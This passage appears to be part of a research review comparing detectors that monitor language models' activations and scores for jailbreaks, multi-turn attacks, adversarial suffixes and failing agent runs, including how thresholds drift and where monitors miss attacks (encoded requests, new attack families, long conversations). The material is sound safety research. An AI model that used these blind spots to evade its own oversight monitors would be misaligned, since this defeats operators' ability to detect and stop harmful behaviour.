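### Where a refusal takes shape

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that the last token is a poor place to look. They ran "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?" through a small model, then copied activations from the bomb question into the cake question, a few layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused to help with the cake.

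Across 40 such pairs of questions, copying worked best in the middle layers at the token just after the harmful word. The effect faded over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. The effect also moved to deeper layers at later tokens. In a larger test on Llama 3.2 3B, copying at the token after the harmful word caused a refusal in over 60% of cases at the best layer, compared with about 30% at the last token.

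An activation depends only on the text up to its token. Text placed before a harmful request can therefore change the request's activations, but text added after it can't, even if the added text stops the model from refusing.

Hu and colleagues built a detector, SALO, on this idea. It reads about 11 middle layers at every token of the prompt and looks for patterns that span three neighbouring layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens. It keeps the strongest match for each pattern. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts, with known jailbreaks removed.

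The table shows the share of attacks that several detectors caught on Llama 3.1 8B, with thresholds set to flag 10% of the safe prompts in XSTest. The attacks are computer-optimised suffixes, natural-language jailbreaks written by the program AutoDAN, and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

| Detector | Suffixes | AutoDAN | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction at the last token | 0.4% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
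| Linear probe | 64.2% | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| SALO | 85.4% | 100% | 98.8% |
| SALO reading each position separately | 80.0% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| SALO with averages instead of maximums | 75.4% | 0% | 96.4% |

The version in the fourth row looks at one layer and one token at a time, so it can't detect patterns across neighbouring layers or tokens. It still does nearly as well as the full detector, and slightly better on prefilling. On suffix attacks, it achieves about three quarters of SALO's advantage over the linear probe, so most of the benefit comes from looking everywhere and keeping the strongest signal. The remaining 5.4 percentage points may come from patterns across layers and tokens, though this comparison covers only one model.

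SALO's lead over the linear probe was larger on Mistral, at 25.5 percentage points for suffix attacks (the paper's text gives it as 75%). Without attacks, the two separated harmful from safe prompts about equally well. SALO can also miss encoded requests, because a model that can't decode a request may not form the internal signs of a refusal.

Doda's attempt to use the highest score across tokens failed because the probe was trained only on last tokens. SALO and the probes of Chrabąszcz and colleagues used the highest score during training as well as at test time, so they learned not to respond strongly to any token in a harmless prompt.

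### Paths across a conversation

In some attacks, a user starts with innocent questions and moves step by step towards a harmful one. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, proposes that such attacks move a model's activations further than ordinary conversations do. At each user turn t, the monitor records the activation vₜ at the last token and calculates five features:

- the size of the latest step, ‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖
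- the similarity in direction between vₜ and vₜ₋₁
- the total path length so far, Cₜ, which is the sum of all the steps
- the change in step size since the previous turn
- the average step size so far

A classifier receives these features along with the activation, and flags the conversation if any turn scores above 0.5. Kulkarni trained it on 1,125 conversations written by a language model and tested it on 797 more. On Gemma 3 27B, a classifier given only the activation caught 76.2% of the attacks. Adding the five features raised this to 93.8%, with a false-alarm rate of 3.5% per conversation. Both detection rates were measured at the 0.5 cutoff, where the two classifiers may have different false-alarm rates.

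Probes trained only on the synthetic data flagged 99.1% of the benign real conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public chat dataset. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports a similar problem with a detector based on gradients, which measure how a model's output changes with small changes in its weights. The detector did well on synthetic benign conversations but much worse on real ones, and thresholds set on the synthetic data didn't carry over to the real conversations.

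Kulkarni then added 1,200 real conversations and 300 attacks from another collection, SafeDialBench, to the training data. The best probe, on Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 89.4% of attacks in a mixed test set with a 2.4% false-alarm rate. It caught 95.5% of the synthetic attacks and all of those from SafeDialBench, but only 55.3% of the real ones, which made up about a sixth of the attacks in the test.

SafeDialBench contains no benign conversations, so a probe can get a perfect result on it by recognising the collection's style. Without SafeDialBench in the training data, the probes caught none of its attacks, which fits this explanation.

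The path features alone were also far from sufficient. On the mixed data, a classifier using only the five features caught 87% to 93% of attacks but flagged 57% to 74% of benign conversations.

### Why longer conversations have longer paths

The total path length after T turns is

C_T = ‖v₂ − v₁‖ + ‖v₃ − v₂‖ + … + ‖v_T − v_(T−1)‖

Path length is the sum of the step sizes between turns. No step has a negative size, so the sum can never fall as a conversation continues. If the activation moves 10 units from each turn to the next, a conversation of 5 turns has a path length of 40 and one of 15 turns has a path length of 140, whatever they are about.

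Suppose the attacks in a training set have 12 turns and a path length of 110, while the benign conversations have 6 turns and a path length of 50. A limit of 80 separates them perfectly, but in use it would flag every benign conversation of 10 turns or more. In Kulkarni's tests, a fixed cutoff on total path length caught 99% to 100% of attacks but also flagged 29% to 62% of benign conversations.

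Kulkarni recognised the problem and removed the turn number from the features, which improved detection by 1.2 percentage points. However, the average step is the path length divided by t − 1, so the classifier can still calculate the turn number exactly from those two features. *PsychoPass* (2026), another study of attacks over several turns, found this kind of substitution. Turn count was the most important feature until the researchers removed it, and then path length became about as important as turn count had been.

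Length may not be the cause of the 99.1% false-alarm rate, because real conversations also differ from synthetic ones in subject and style. After retraining on real data, the probes flagged at most 2.9% of benign conversations with over 20 turns, compared with about 5% of those with 10 or fewer. But they also detected fewer real attacks in the long conversations, 31–42% compared with 53–58% in the short ones. Both rates would fall if the retrained probes generally gave long conversations lower scores.

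A simple check is to test how well length does by itself. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) does this for a score meant to detect harmful fine-tuning data from the changes between a model's checkpoints. The average length of the training answers distinguished models trained on 5% harmful data from clean ones with an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.70, while the score reached at least 0.98. The score and the share of harmful data still had a correlation of at least 0.95 after the researchers removed whatever length could predict from both.

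Researchers can also compare conversations of equal length, or cut them all at the same turn. *PsychoPass* recommends reporting results with and without this correction, since the difference between them shows how much length contributes. A working monitor could have a separate threshold for each turn, set using benign conversations that reached that turn, much as FAIL-Detect does for each step of a robot's task.

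*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that path measurements still varied with problem difficulty after a correction for length. In competitive programming, models trained to reason took more direct paths on harder problems. The difference between these models and ordinary ones was weaker in maths and logic.

A detector can reasonably use output length if length is part of the problem it is meant to detect. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) describes a detector for runaway reasoning that takes the number of tokens so far as one of its inputs. The researchers report that signs of trouble can appear while the output is still a normal length, so the detector doesn't depend on length alone.

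Topic is harder to rule out as an explanation. Changing the subject also moves the activation, and Lu and colleagues found that the latest message largely determined the position of a model's internal state. Kulkarni's benign conversations cover some of the same fields as the attacks, such as computer security, but the study doesn't pair each attack with a benign conversation on the same topic.

Kulkarni argues that the probe doesn't rely on content, because removing the 1,000 most important content features reduced accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into many separate features. But more than 64,000 other features remained and could have carried much of the same information. The content features together accounted for 93.9% of the importance that the classifier assigned to its inputs.

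### Testing the order itself

*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) tests whether the order of changes in a model's activations matters, which most of these studies do not. Its detector reads those changes in order as the model works on a question. The researchers compared it with a network that averages over the same changes and so ignores their order.

When both detectors were trained on one set of questions and tested on others, the one that used the order of the internal states was more accurate by 3.6 to 6.1 percentage points. On new questions from the same set, the two were within two points of each other in two of three cases. Order therefore seems to help most when the test questions come from a different set than the training questions. But the two networks differ in design, which may account for some of the gap.

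Shuffling the readings tests whether their order matters without changing the detector. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes a model's reasoning as switching between a few patterns of internal movement from sentence to sentence. When the sentences were put in random order, this description predicted the internal states worse than a simple linear model in every setting. So the order of internal states does contain information, although this study didn't use it to detect harm.

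The best-supported finding about harm is that reading many tokens catches attacks that a last-token reading misses. SALO's small advantage over its single-position version is the only direct evidence that patterns across neighbouring tokens and layers help further. Doda could test whether order matters by shuffling the tokens' activations before scoring them. Shuffling would not change the number of turns or the topics in Kulkarni's conversations, so a fair test there would also need benign conversations of the same length on the same subjects.

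## At equal false-alarm rates, are trajectory alarms faster or more sensitive?

In theory, CUSUM detects a small, lasting shift several times faster than a fixed threshold with the same false-alarm rate. But a language model's scores are correlated, and the change may last only a few tokens. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 compare the two kinds of alarm on real models, with conflicting results.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

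Both alarms should use the same score. If the trajectory alarm uses a neural network's score and the fixed threshold uses a simple linear one, the trajectory alarm may perform better only because its score is better. Gao adds that both should have the same information at the same point in the task. They also need the same calibration data and the same target false-alarm rate. Researchers should check the actual rates too, since two alarms with the same target can end up with very different ones.

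False alarms also have to be counted in the same unit for both alarms, and the choice of unit matters. Adding up scores changes how false alarms cluster, so two alarms with the same rate per token can interrupt very different numbers of conversations. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) avoids this problem in its tests of early detection by counting false alarms per answer, with a threshold set from the highest score in each safe answer. It used only 28 safe answers to set the threshold, so the lowest false-alarm rate it could guarantee on average was one in 29, or 3.4%.

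Finally, the delay has to include the cases an alarm misses.

None of the five studies meets all these conditions, although Itkin comes closest.

### Invented content: where the speed comes from

Itkin tested detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of language-model answers in which people have marked the invented passages. The test set has 2,700 answers, 943 of which contain at least one invented passage. The detectors don't use activations. They use 33 features for each token, drawn from text statistics, word probabilities and the output of a program that estimates whether one text supports another.

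Itkin joined all the clean answers into one long stream and adjusted each detector's limit until false alarms came once per 100 tokens on average. The delay in the table covers only the cases each detector caught.

| Score | Rule | Delay in tokens | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Cutoff | 30.8 | 31% |
| Decision trees | Cutoff | 17.9 | 40% |
| Decision trees | CUSUM | 13.4 | – |
| Recurrent network | Cutoff | 13.4 | 30% |
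| Recurrent network | CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

A recurrent network carries a state from token to token, so its score already depends on earlier tokens. The linear score and the decision trees have no such state.

The CUSUM alarm in the last row is almost three times as fast as the cutoff in the first, but most of the improvement comes from a better score. Replacing the linear score with decision trees, without adding any memory, saves 12.9 tokens, about two thirds of the total. Accumulating the trees' scores with CUSUM saves another 4.5, just under a quarter, and replacing the trees with the recurrent network saves the remaining 1.9.

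The first two savings are larger than chance would explain, with 95% confidence intervals of 8.8 to 17.0 tokens and 1.8 to 7.1 tokens. The third could be zero. When Itkin retrained the detectors with five different random seeds, accumulation saved an average of 3.4 tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.7. It also saved about 4.5 tokens when applied to the linear score, so the gain doesn't depend on starting with a good score.

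A better way of adding up the scores wouldn't help much more. Itkin estimates that the CUSUM already uses about 90% of the evidence in the recurrent network's score. Most of the loss happens earlier, when the network reduces the features to a single score. This is the main reason the delay is far above the theoretical minimum of 1.3 tokens (or 1.6, with a different estimate of the evidence).

A better score is hard to get, though. Itkin had the language model answer each question five more times and measured how far these answers contradicted the original. This added a good deal of evidence to the features, but the retrained detector was no faster. A CUSUM that reacts to changes in how the features vary together, instead of changes in their averages, helped a little. It caught 6.5 percentage points more cases than the decision trees with a cutoff, with a similar delay, but only in answers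 from open-weight models.

The missed cases complicate the picture. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the decision trees with a cutoff caught 40% of cases and the recurrent CUSUM caught 24%. Suppose a missed case costs M tokens of delay. The average delay over all cases is then

- trees with a cutoff: 0.40 × 17.9 + 0.60 × M
- recurrent CUSUM: 0.24 × 11.5 + 0.76 × M

The trees have the shorter average delay if M is more than about 28 tokens. Itkin counts each miss as a delay of all the tokens left in the answer after the invention begins, and the reported averages of 56 to 66 tokens imply that M is about 70 or more. So the CUSUM may have no advantage at this false-alarm rate once misses are included. Another of Itkin's tables gives the recurrent CUSUM a recall of 31%, which would raise the 28-token figure to about 40 but not change the conclusion. Itkin doesn't report the delay with misses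 included for each step of the breakdown.

With fewer false alarms, the CUSUM does better:

| One false alarm per | Trees with a cutoff | Recurrent network with a cutoff | Recurrent network with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 14.4 tokens, 38% caught | 11.2 tokens, 26% caught | 9.0 tokens, 19% caught |
| 100 tokens | 17.9 tokens, 40% caught | 13.4 tokens, 30% caught | 11.5 tokens, 24% caught |
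| 200 tokens | 21.4 tokens, 33% caught | 14.0 tokens, 27% caught | 13.3 tokens, 32% caught |

The CUSUM catches more cases as its limit rises, probably because Itkin counts an alarm before the invention begins as a miss, and a stricter limit produces fewer of these early alarms. At one false alarm per 200 tokens, the CUSUM catches about as many cases as the trees, eight tokens sooner. It also beats a cutoff on the same recurrent score, but only by 0.7 tokens in speed and five percentage points in recall. A real service would need far fewer false alarms than one per 200 tokens, so the last row is the most relevant, but Itkin didn't test stricter limits.

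### One limit against a sequential test

Itkin's detectors look for the point where an answer goes wrong. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) addresses the simpler question of whether a whole run will succeed or fail. Its method takes scores from a verifier, a second model that rates each step of an AI agent's work, and turns them into a sequential test.

After each step, a small classifier reads all the scores so far and estimates the probability that the run will fail. The test statistic is

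M = (P(failure | scores) / P(success | scores)) × (P(success) / P(failure))

where the second fraction uses the overall rates of success and failure. If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives this one a 20% chance of success, M is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4), or 6. The scores so far are then six times as likely in a run that fails as in one that succeeds. The scores don't have to be independent, because the classifier looks at the whole sequence.

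With perfect estimates, M would be an e-process, and an alarm limit of 1/α would guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α. The estimates aren't perfect, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the limit from the highest value of M in each successful calibration run. They compared this test with four alternatives, including a fixed cutoff calibrated the same way. The table shows results for the test and three of the alternatives on HotpotQA, a set of questions for a tool-using agent, with a target false-alarm rate of at most 40% per run.

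| Rule | Failed runs caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential test, calibrated limit | 78% | 31% |
| Sequential test, limit close to 1/α | 84% | 41% |
| Cutoff on the verifier's score, calibrated | 36% | 12% |
| Cutoff on the verifier's score, uncalibrated | 84% | 60% |

The calibrated sequential test was more than twice as sensitive as the calibrated cutoff, but part of that gap may arise because the cutoff produced only 12% false alarms when it was allowed 40%. The verifier here is a language model that writes its probabilities as text, probably often in round numbers, so many runs may have tied scores. Lowering the cutoff to the next score might then have pushed the false-alarm rate above 40%.

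The two cutoff rows allow a fairer comparison. An operator who switched at random between the two cutoffs, using the looser one about 40% of the time, would have a false-alarm rate of 31% and catch about 55% of the failed runs. The sequential test catches 78% at the same false-alarm rate, so it is still clearly better, but its advantage is much smaller than in the published comparison.

Part of this advantage comes from the sequential test's separate classifier for each step, rather than from memory. The test can learn that a score of 0.6 is normal at step 1 and worrying at step 6, while a fixed cutoff treats that score the same at both steps. Testing a cutoff that varies by step would show how much of the advantage this explains, but Sadhuka and colleagues didn't do so.

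On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the sequential test was also faster. With a 30% target, it halted failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while every alternative took at least 6.8.

Schirmer and colleagues repeated the comparison and reached a different conclusion. They compared two fixed cutoffs with both versions of the sequential test. One cutoff was calibrated to control false alarms on average, and the other to control them with high confidence. All four methods used the same verifier scores and calibration data.

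| Test | Verifier | Most cases caught | Earliest alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | A model trained to check each step | The high-confidence cutoff and the calibrated test are about equal | Cutoffs |
| FineHarm: harmful answers | A model trained to spot harm at each token | Cutoffs, near 100% | Cutoffs |
| Red-team conversations | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | Calibrated sequential test, below 80% | Cutoffs |

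Every rule kept false alarms within the target except the sequential test with a limit of 1/α, which exceeded it on Mistral 7B's maths answers at targets of 5% and 10%. That test also caught the most wrong answers at low targets, but its extra false alarms make this result hard to trust.

On the maths answers, the cutoffs raised their alarms about halfway through, and the sequential tests raised theirs much later. These delays aren't directly comparable, because Schirmer and colleagues measure delay only on the cases each rule caught, and the rules didn't all catch the same cases.

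Suppose there are ten wrong answers of ten steps each. The cutoff catches five of them, all at step 4. The sequential test catches the same five at step 4 and three more at step 9. Among caught answers, the average delay is 4 steps for the cutoff and 5.9 for the test, although the test is no slower on any answer. If each miss counts as ten steps, the averages are 7.0 for the cutoff and 6.7 for the test, so the test has the shorter average delay.

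This can't be the whole explanation, because on FineHarm the cutoffs both caught the most cases and raised the earliest alarms. A sequential test can also be slow because it weighs a bad score against all the good ones before it. If a maths answer has five sound steps and then a clear mistake, a cutoff reacts at once to the low score at step 6, but the classifier behind the sequential test may need a second low score before M crosses the limit.

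The quality of the verifier could explain why the two studies disagree. A strong verifier may score a single bad step so decisively that accumulating scores across steps adds little. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on harmful content, the weakest verifier was Llama Guard, which had not been trained for this kind of early detection, and the sequential test caught the most with it. The choice of score had a larger effect than the choice of rule. All four rules caught far fewer wrong answers when they used the model's own word probabilities instead of the trained verifier's scores.

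Cutoffs are also easier to set up. The sequential test needs a classifier for every step, so the calibration data must include enough long runs to train the classifiers for later steps. Neither study used scores based on activations.

### Adding up entropy across a prompt

The strongest evidence for accumulation comes from a study of adversarial suffixes, which are strings that a program optimises to make a model accept a harmful request. Early suffixes looked like gibberish, so a filter could catch them by their high perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the model. Newer ones read more like normal writing. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) looks instead for a lasting rise in entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token predictions are as it reads the prompt.

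The detector needs no training. It uses the entropy of the model's next-token predictions rather than its activations. It estimates the typical entropy and its spread from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a service places before every conversation. It then standardises the entropy at each of the user's tokens against this baseline and adds up the results with a CUSUM.

The researchers tested six models on 1,012 attacks from five families and 1,012 benign prompts chosen to have similar perplexity. The baseline was windowed perplexity, which splits the prompt into short stretches and scores it by the most surprising one. They set each threshold to maximize F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Across the models, F1 ranged from 0.77 to 0.85 for the CUSUM and from 0.74 to 0.83 for the best windowed baseline. The CUSUM scored higher on five models and tied on Vicuna 7B.

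These results mix two changes, since the detectors differ in both the signal and the rule. A further test on Llama 2 7B separates them:

| Signal | F1, highest single token | F1, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at each token | 0.734 | 0.874 |
| Entropy | 0.699 | 0.818 |

Here the alarm rule matters more than the signal. Adding a CUSUM raises F1 by 12 to 14 points, while switching from entropy to surprise raises it by 4 to 6. The choice of limit doesn't explain the gain from CUSUM, because AUROC doesn't depend on the limit and also rises, from 0.783 to 0.918 for surprise and from 0.706 to 0.878 for entropy.

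The study didn't match false-alarm rates, but a smaller test gives enough detail to compare the rules. On 724 attacks and 790 benign prompts with similar perplexity, the entropy CUSUM caught 84% of attacks and flagged 29% of benign prompts, while windowed perplexity caught 82% and flagged 37%. The CUSUM was better on both measures, but its false-alarm rate would still make it nearly unusable in a service.

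The CUSUM was also better at locating the attack. On Llama 2 7B, it never went off before the suffix began. With windowed perplexity, 13% to 38% of flagged prompts had either an alarm that started before the suffix and continued into it, or separate alarms before and after the suffix began.

The CUSUM's advantage disappeared on new kinds of attack. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the limits without one attack family and then tested on that family, the CUSUM's average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49 and the baseline's was 0.47 to 0.51. The comparison slightly favours the baseline, because the baseline's scores use the window size that worked best in each test.

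Part of the gain from accumulation could also come from prompt length. The main results use an allowance of zero, so only chance lowers the sum on ordinary text. An allowance of −0.5 improved F1 on all six models, while an allowance of 0.5 made it worse, dropping the CUSUM below the baseline on both Vicuna models. With an allowance of −0.5, a token with normal entropy still adds 0.5 to the sum, so a longer prompt gets a higher score regardless of content. Attacks may be longer than typical benign questions because each is a request with a suffix added, and the researchers matched the two groups on perplexity, not on length. Adding harmless text as long as the attack suffixes to the benign prompts would test whether length explains part of the gain.

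### Adding up risk across turns

Only one of the five studies, *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), applies its sequential detector to internal states. It aims to stop attacks that build up over several turns. Before each reply, the detector reads the activation at layer 19 of Qwen2.5 7B and measures it along five directions linked to refusal. It then combines these measurements with 64 learned features into a risk score. A CUSUM adds up the log-odds of these scores from turn to turn.

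When the sum is high but still below the limit, a second component, a small network, predicts how the internal state would change over the next three turns. It makes eight predictions using messages drawn from known attacks and eight using harmless messages. If the sum rises much more in the attack predictions than in the harmless ones, the detector raises an alarm early.

Yan and colleagues measure speed by the lead, the number of turns from the alarm to the first harmful answer. A negative lead means the alarm came after that answer. The ranges cover three sets of conversations.

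| Detector | Lead in turns | False-alarm rate per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Five text classifiers that judge each turn separately | −0.89 to −0.07 | 11.5–23.8% |
| Three versions of the model retrained to refuse | 0.23 to 0.55 | 4.2–9.4% |
| SafeDream | 1.06 to 1.20 | 6.6–8.0% |

SafeDream gives the earliest warning, but this is only weak evidence that accumulation helps. The text classifiers in the comparison ran at their default thresholds and use entirely different scores. Some judge the model's answers, so they could hardly raise an alarm before a harmful answer appeared. The researchers also counted refusals by the retrained models as alarms, although these models aren't detectors. The formula for the warning's lead is also undefined for an attack that never raises an alarm.

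Removing parts of SafeDream gives a more direct comparison. These figures come from XGuard-Train, where conversations have about five turns.

| Version | Lead in turns | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Without CUSUM | 1.49 | 93.8% | 13.8% |
| Without looking ahead | 0.53 | 75.4% | 10.2% |

Without CUSUM, the detector was faster and caught more attacks, but it also raised more false alarms. Yan and colleagues conclude that CUSUM is essential for keeping false alarms down. A higher limit on each turn's score would also have reduced false alarms, though the detector would have been somewhat slower and caught fewer attacks. To show that CUSUM does this better, they would have to raise that limit until the false-alarm rate matched the 7.9% rate with CUSUM and then compare the two versions, which they don't report doing.

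In the last row, removing the look-ahead raised the false-alarm rate. Looking ahead can only add alarms to those the CUSUM raises by itself, so removing it should lower the rate or leave it unchanged. The increase suggests that the researchers also retrained the score or changed the limits for this version. If so, those changes may explain part of the difference in lead.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the order of the turns matters. They paired each attack with a harmless conversation on the same topic and of similar length, so neither topic nor length could explain a trajectory detector's success. Their network separated the two kinds of conversation with an AUROC of 0.908, and shuffling the turns reduced this to 0.633. A network that processed each turn separately reached only 0.517.

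This would be good evidence that the path contains information that single turns lack, but other results in the paper don't fit that interpretation. Shuffling also reduced the AUROC of the network that processes turns separately, to 0.410, although turn order shouldn't affect it. Another version of SafeDream, which the paper describes as single-turn classification, caught 83.0% of attacks with a 9.8% false-alarm rate. That would be impossible if single turns were as uninformative as an AUROC of 0.517 implies.

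### Better scores or more memory?

These studies can be read as evidence that accumulation matters, or that the score matters more. Accumulation raised F1 by 12 to 14 points for adversarial suffixes, and a sequential test caught many more failed runs on HotpotQA than a cutoff would have at a similar false-alarm rate. But Itkin's decision trees saved nearly three times as many tokens as CUSUM did, and a trained verifier improved Schirmer and colleagues' monitors more than any change of rule did.

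The second reading has better support where researchers separated the two effects and controlled false alarms. But "score" and "memory" aren't fully separate. Itkin's recurrent network took about four tokens longer to react when it was trained on shuffled text, so some of its accumulation happens inside the score. Alfano and colleagues also built their cyber probe around a recurrent network, and adding a CUSUM to that kind of score should help less.

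The results also differ because the alarms are detecting different kinds of change. A wrong step in a proof can be obvious from one score, while an adversarial suffix may shift each token's score only slightly, but over many tokens. The table shows how much this matters when everything else is equal. It assumes conversations of 1,000 tokens, independent scores that follow a bell curve, and a false-alarm rate of 1% per conversation for both rules. Under these assumptions, the fixed threshold is about 4.3 standard deviations, and a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 has a limit of about 9.7. The CUSUM figures are approximate.

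| Change in the average score | Chance that the cutoff detects it | Chance that CUSUM detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations for 1 token | 40% | Almost 0% |
| 4 standard deviations for 3 tokens | 78% | About 75% |
| 1 standard deviation for 11 tokens | 0.6% | About 17% |
| 1 standard deviation for 40 tokens | 2% | Over 95% |

A cutoff suits a large, brief change, such as a single dangerous instruction in an otherwise normal answer, and CUSUM suits a small, lasting one. Neither rule does well in the third row, which is close to Itkin's invented passages, and only a better score would help much. If the score separated the same 11 tokens by three standard deviations instead of one, the cutoff would detect about 70% of the passages and CUSUM nearly all of them.

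Correlation between tokens narrows the gap between the two kinds of alarm. Scores may be less correlated across turns, but there are few of them. In a five-turn conversation, a CUSUM has at most five scores to add, and it is useful only if it raises the alarm before the last one.

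## What happens to an alarm when normal behaviour changes?

The comparisons so far assume that benign scores keep the distribution they had during calibration. That distribution can change when new users bring new topics, when long conversations move the model's internal state, or when operators replace the model but keep the old monitor. Machine-learning researchers call a related problem concept drift. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, by Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, uses the term mainly for a change in the relation between a system's inputs and what it has to predict. An alarm can fail even if that relation holds, because its limit is fixed and the scores may move.

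### How a small shift changes the error rates

Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores follow the same curve but with an average of 3. A limit of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows what happens if every score moves by the same amount and the limit stays at 2.33.

| Shift, in standard deviations | False-alarm rate | Recall |
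|---|---|---|
| −1.3 | 0.01% | 27% |
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 57% |
| 0 | 1% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% |
| 1.3 | 15% | 98% |

The AUROC is 0.98 in every row. A wider spread also raises the false-alarm rate, which reaches 3.7% if the benign average stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows by 30%.

A lasting shift harms a CUSUM more than a fixed cutoff, as does an error in the estimated benign average. If the benign average rises by half a standard deviation, a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5 gives a false alarm every 38 steps on average, while a fixed cutoff at 3 gives one every 161. The shift cancels out the allowance, so the CUSUM's running sum no longer tends to fall back to zero.

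### New users and new topics

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four jailbreak detectors, which read a model's internal signals, on four chat models. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training, and then applied it to benign messages from real users. A linear probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8% of these messages, depending on the model. A detector that tracks a prompt's position relative to harmful and harmless examples from layer to layer flagged 11.6% to 27.2%.

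The researchers used only 200 prompts to set the limits, so chance alone could have produced rates up to about 9%. Most results were higher. Part of the gap probably arose because these two detectors were also trained on Dolly prompts, which would give Dolly unusually low scores.

When the researchers set the limits on real messages instead, the false-alarm rate returned to about 5%, but recall fell. The linear probe's average recall over 12 kinds of jailbreak dropped from 77–95% to 40–71%. Much of the higher recall had therefore depended on a false-alarm rate well above the target. The loss can also fall mainly on one kind of attack. On Llama 2, the layer-by-layer detector caught every example of one kind when the false-alarm rate was 7.6%, but only 11.4% of them when it was 5.4%.

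Testing a threshold on one new topic may not reveal that false alarms increase on others. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate in each of 20 subject areas and applied each threshold to the other areas. The median false-alarm rate was 7%, but in the worst 5% of pairs it was at least 26%. The probe still ranked cases fairly well, with an AUROC of at least 0.79 for every pair.

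Resetting an alarm's threshold on new calibration data can restore its false-alarm rate even if the underlying score is useless for detection. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate on benign prompts from another source flagged 27% to 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Resetting the thresholds on half of the XSTest prompts brought the false-alarm rate on the other half back to about 5%, but recall at that rate ranged from 6.2% to 86.0%, depending on the probe.

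*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) shows that a new limit can correct a shift in a probe's scores but not a collapse in their ranking. When probes were moved between two sets of safety tests that combine images and text, the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to as much as 79.5%. New limits corrected the false-alarm rate, but average recall was only 6.4% to 14.4%. Even limits chosen using the test answers raised recall to at most 14.8%, while probes trained on the new data reached 34.4% to 88.9%. An operator facing a ranking collapse needs new labelled examples and a new probe.

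### Long conversations

The ranking can also reverse within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed conversations in which a model comes to describe itself as conscious or as a god, and tested the classifier after each turn.

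The probe kept scoring true answers higher than false ones on basic science questions, but it began to do the opposite on questions about the conversation's subject. Scripts written by a different model had the same effect, while a science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker one. An operator who checked such a probe with general questions would therefore conclude that it worked, even while it was wrong about the conversation's subject. However, the researchers chose dramatic conversations, and some of their questions, such as whether the model has experiences, have no agreed answer. They also didn't test probes for harmful requests.

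Alarms that look for irregular paths can also give false alarms, because benign paths can become irregular. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) detects invented content by having the model continue a dialogue and looking for spikes in its scores. Factual dialogues also began to show spikes in very long continuations, so the study recommends stopping after about 20 turns.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested drift detectors on 100-turn conversations. All the signals came from the models' outputs, not their internal states, so the study is only indirect evidence about activation monitors. The models had to track things like a budget or the stock in several warehouses, and every turn had an exact right answer. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions didn't get harder.

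GPT-4o-mini's text gave little sign that its accuracy was falling. As accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between repeated samples of the model's reasoning rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Accuracy also began to fall at the first turn, so a detector had no normal period to use as a reference.

Şenol then prevented the decline by replacing the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state, and changed the difficulty of the questions at set turns. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected the change within 33 turns in only 6 of 18 dialogues on Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. The rule directly tracked the share of recent answers that were correct, which a real operator wouldn't know, so an indirect signal didn't cause the failure.

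The rule failed partly because it averaged over 20 turns and then ignored its first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40. In 12 of the 18 dialogues, the first change came at turn 34. A later version compared each answer with the first 30 turns and caught 14 of 18 changes on Llama and 15 of 18 on Gemma, but it raised alarms in 3 of the 12 Llama dialogues where the difficulty never changed.

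One conversation also contains little evidence. If W is the number of turns in the average and m is the number of conversations combined, the smallest drop in accuracy that a single test can reliably detect is

δ = (z_(1−α) · σ₀ + z_β · σ₁)/√(mW)

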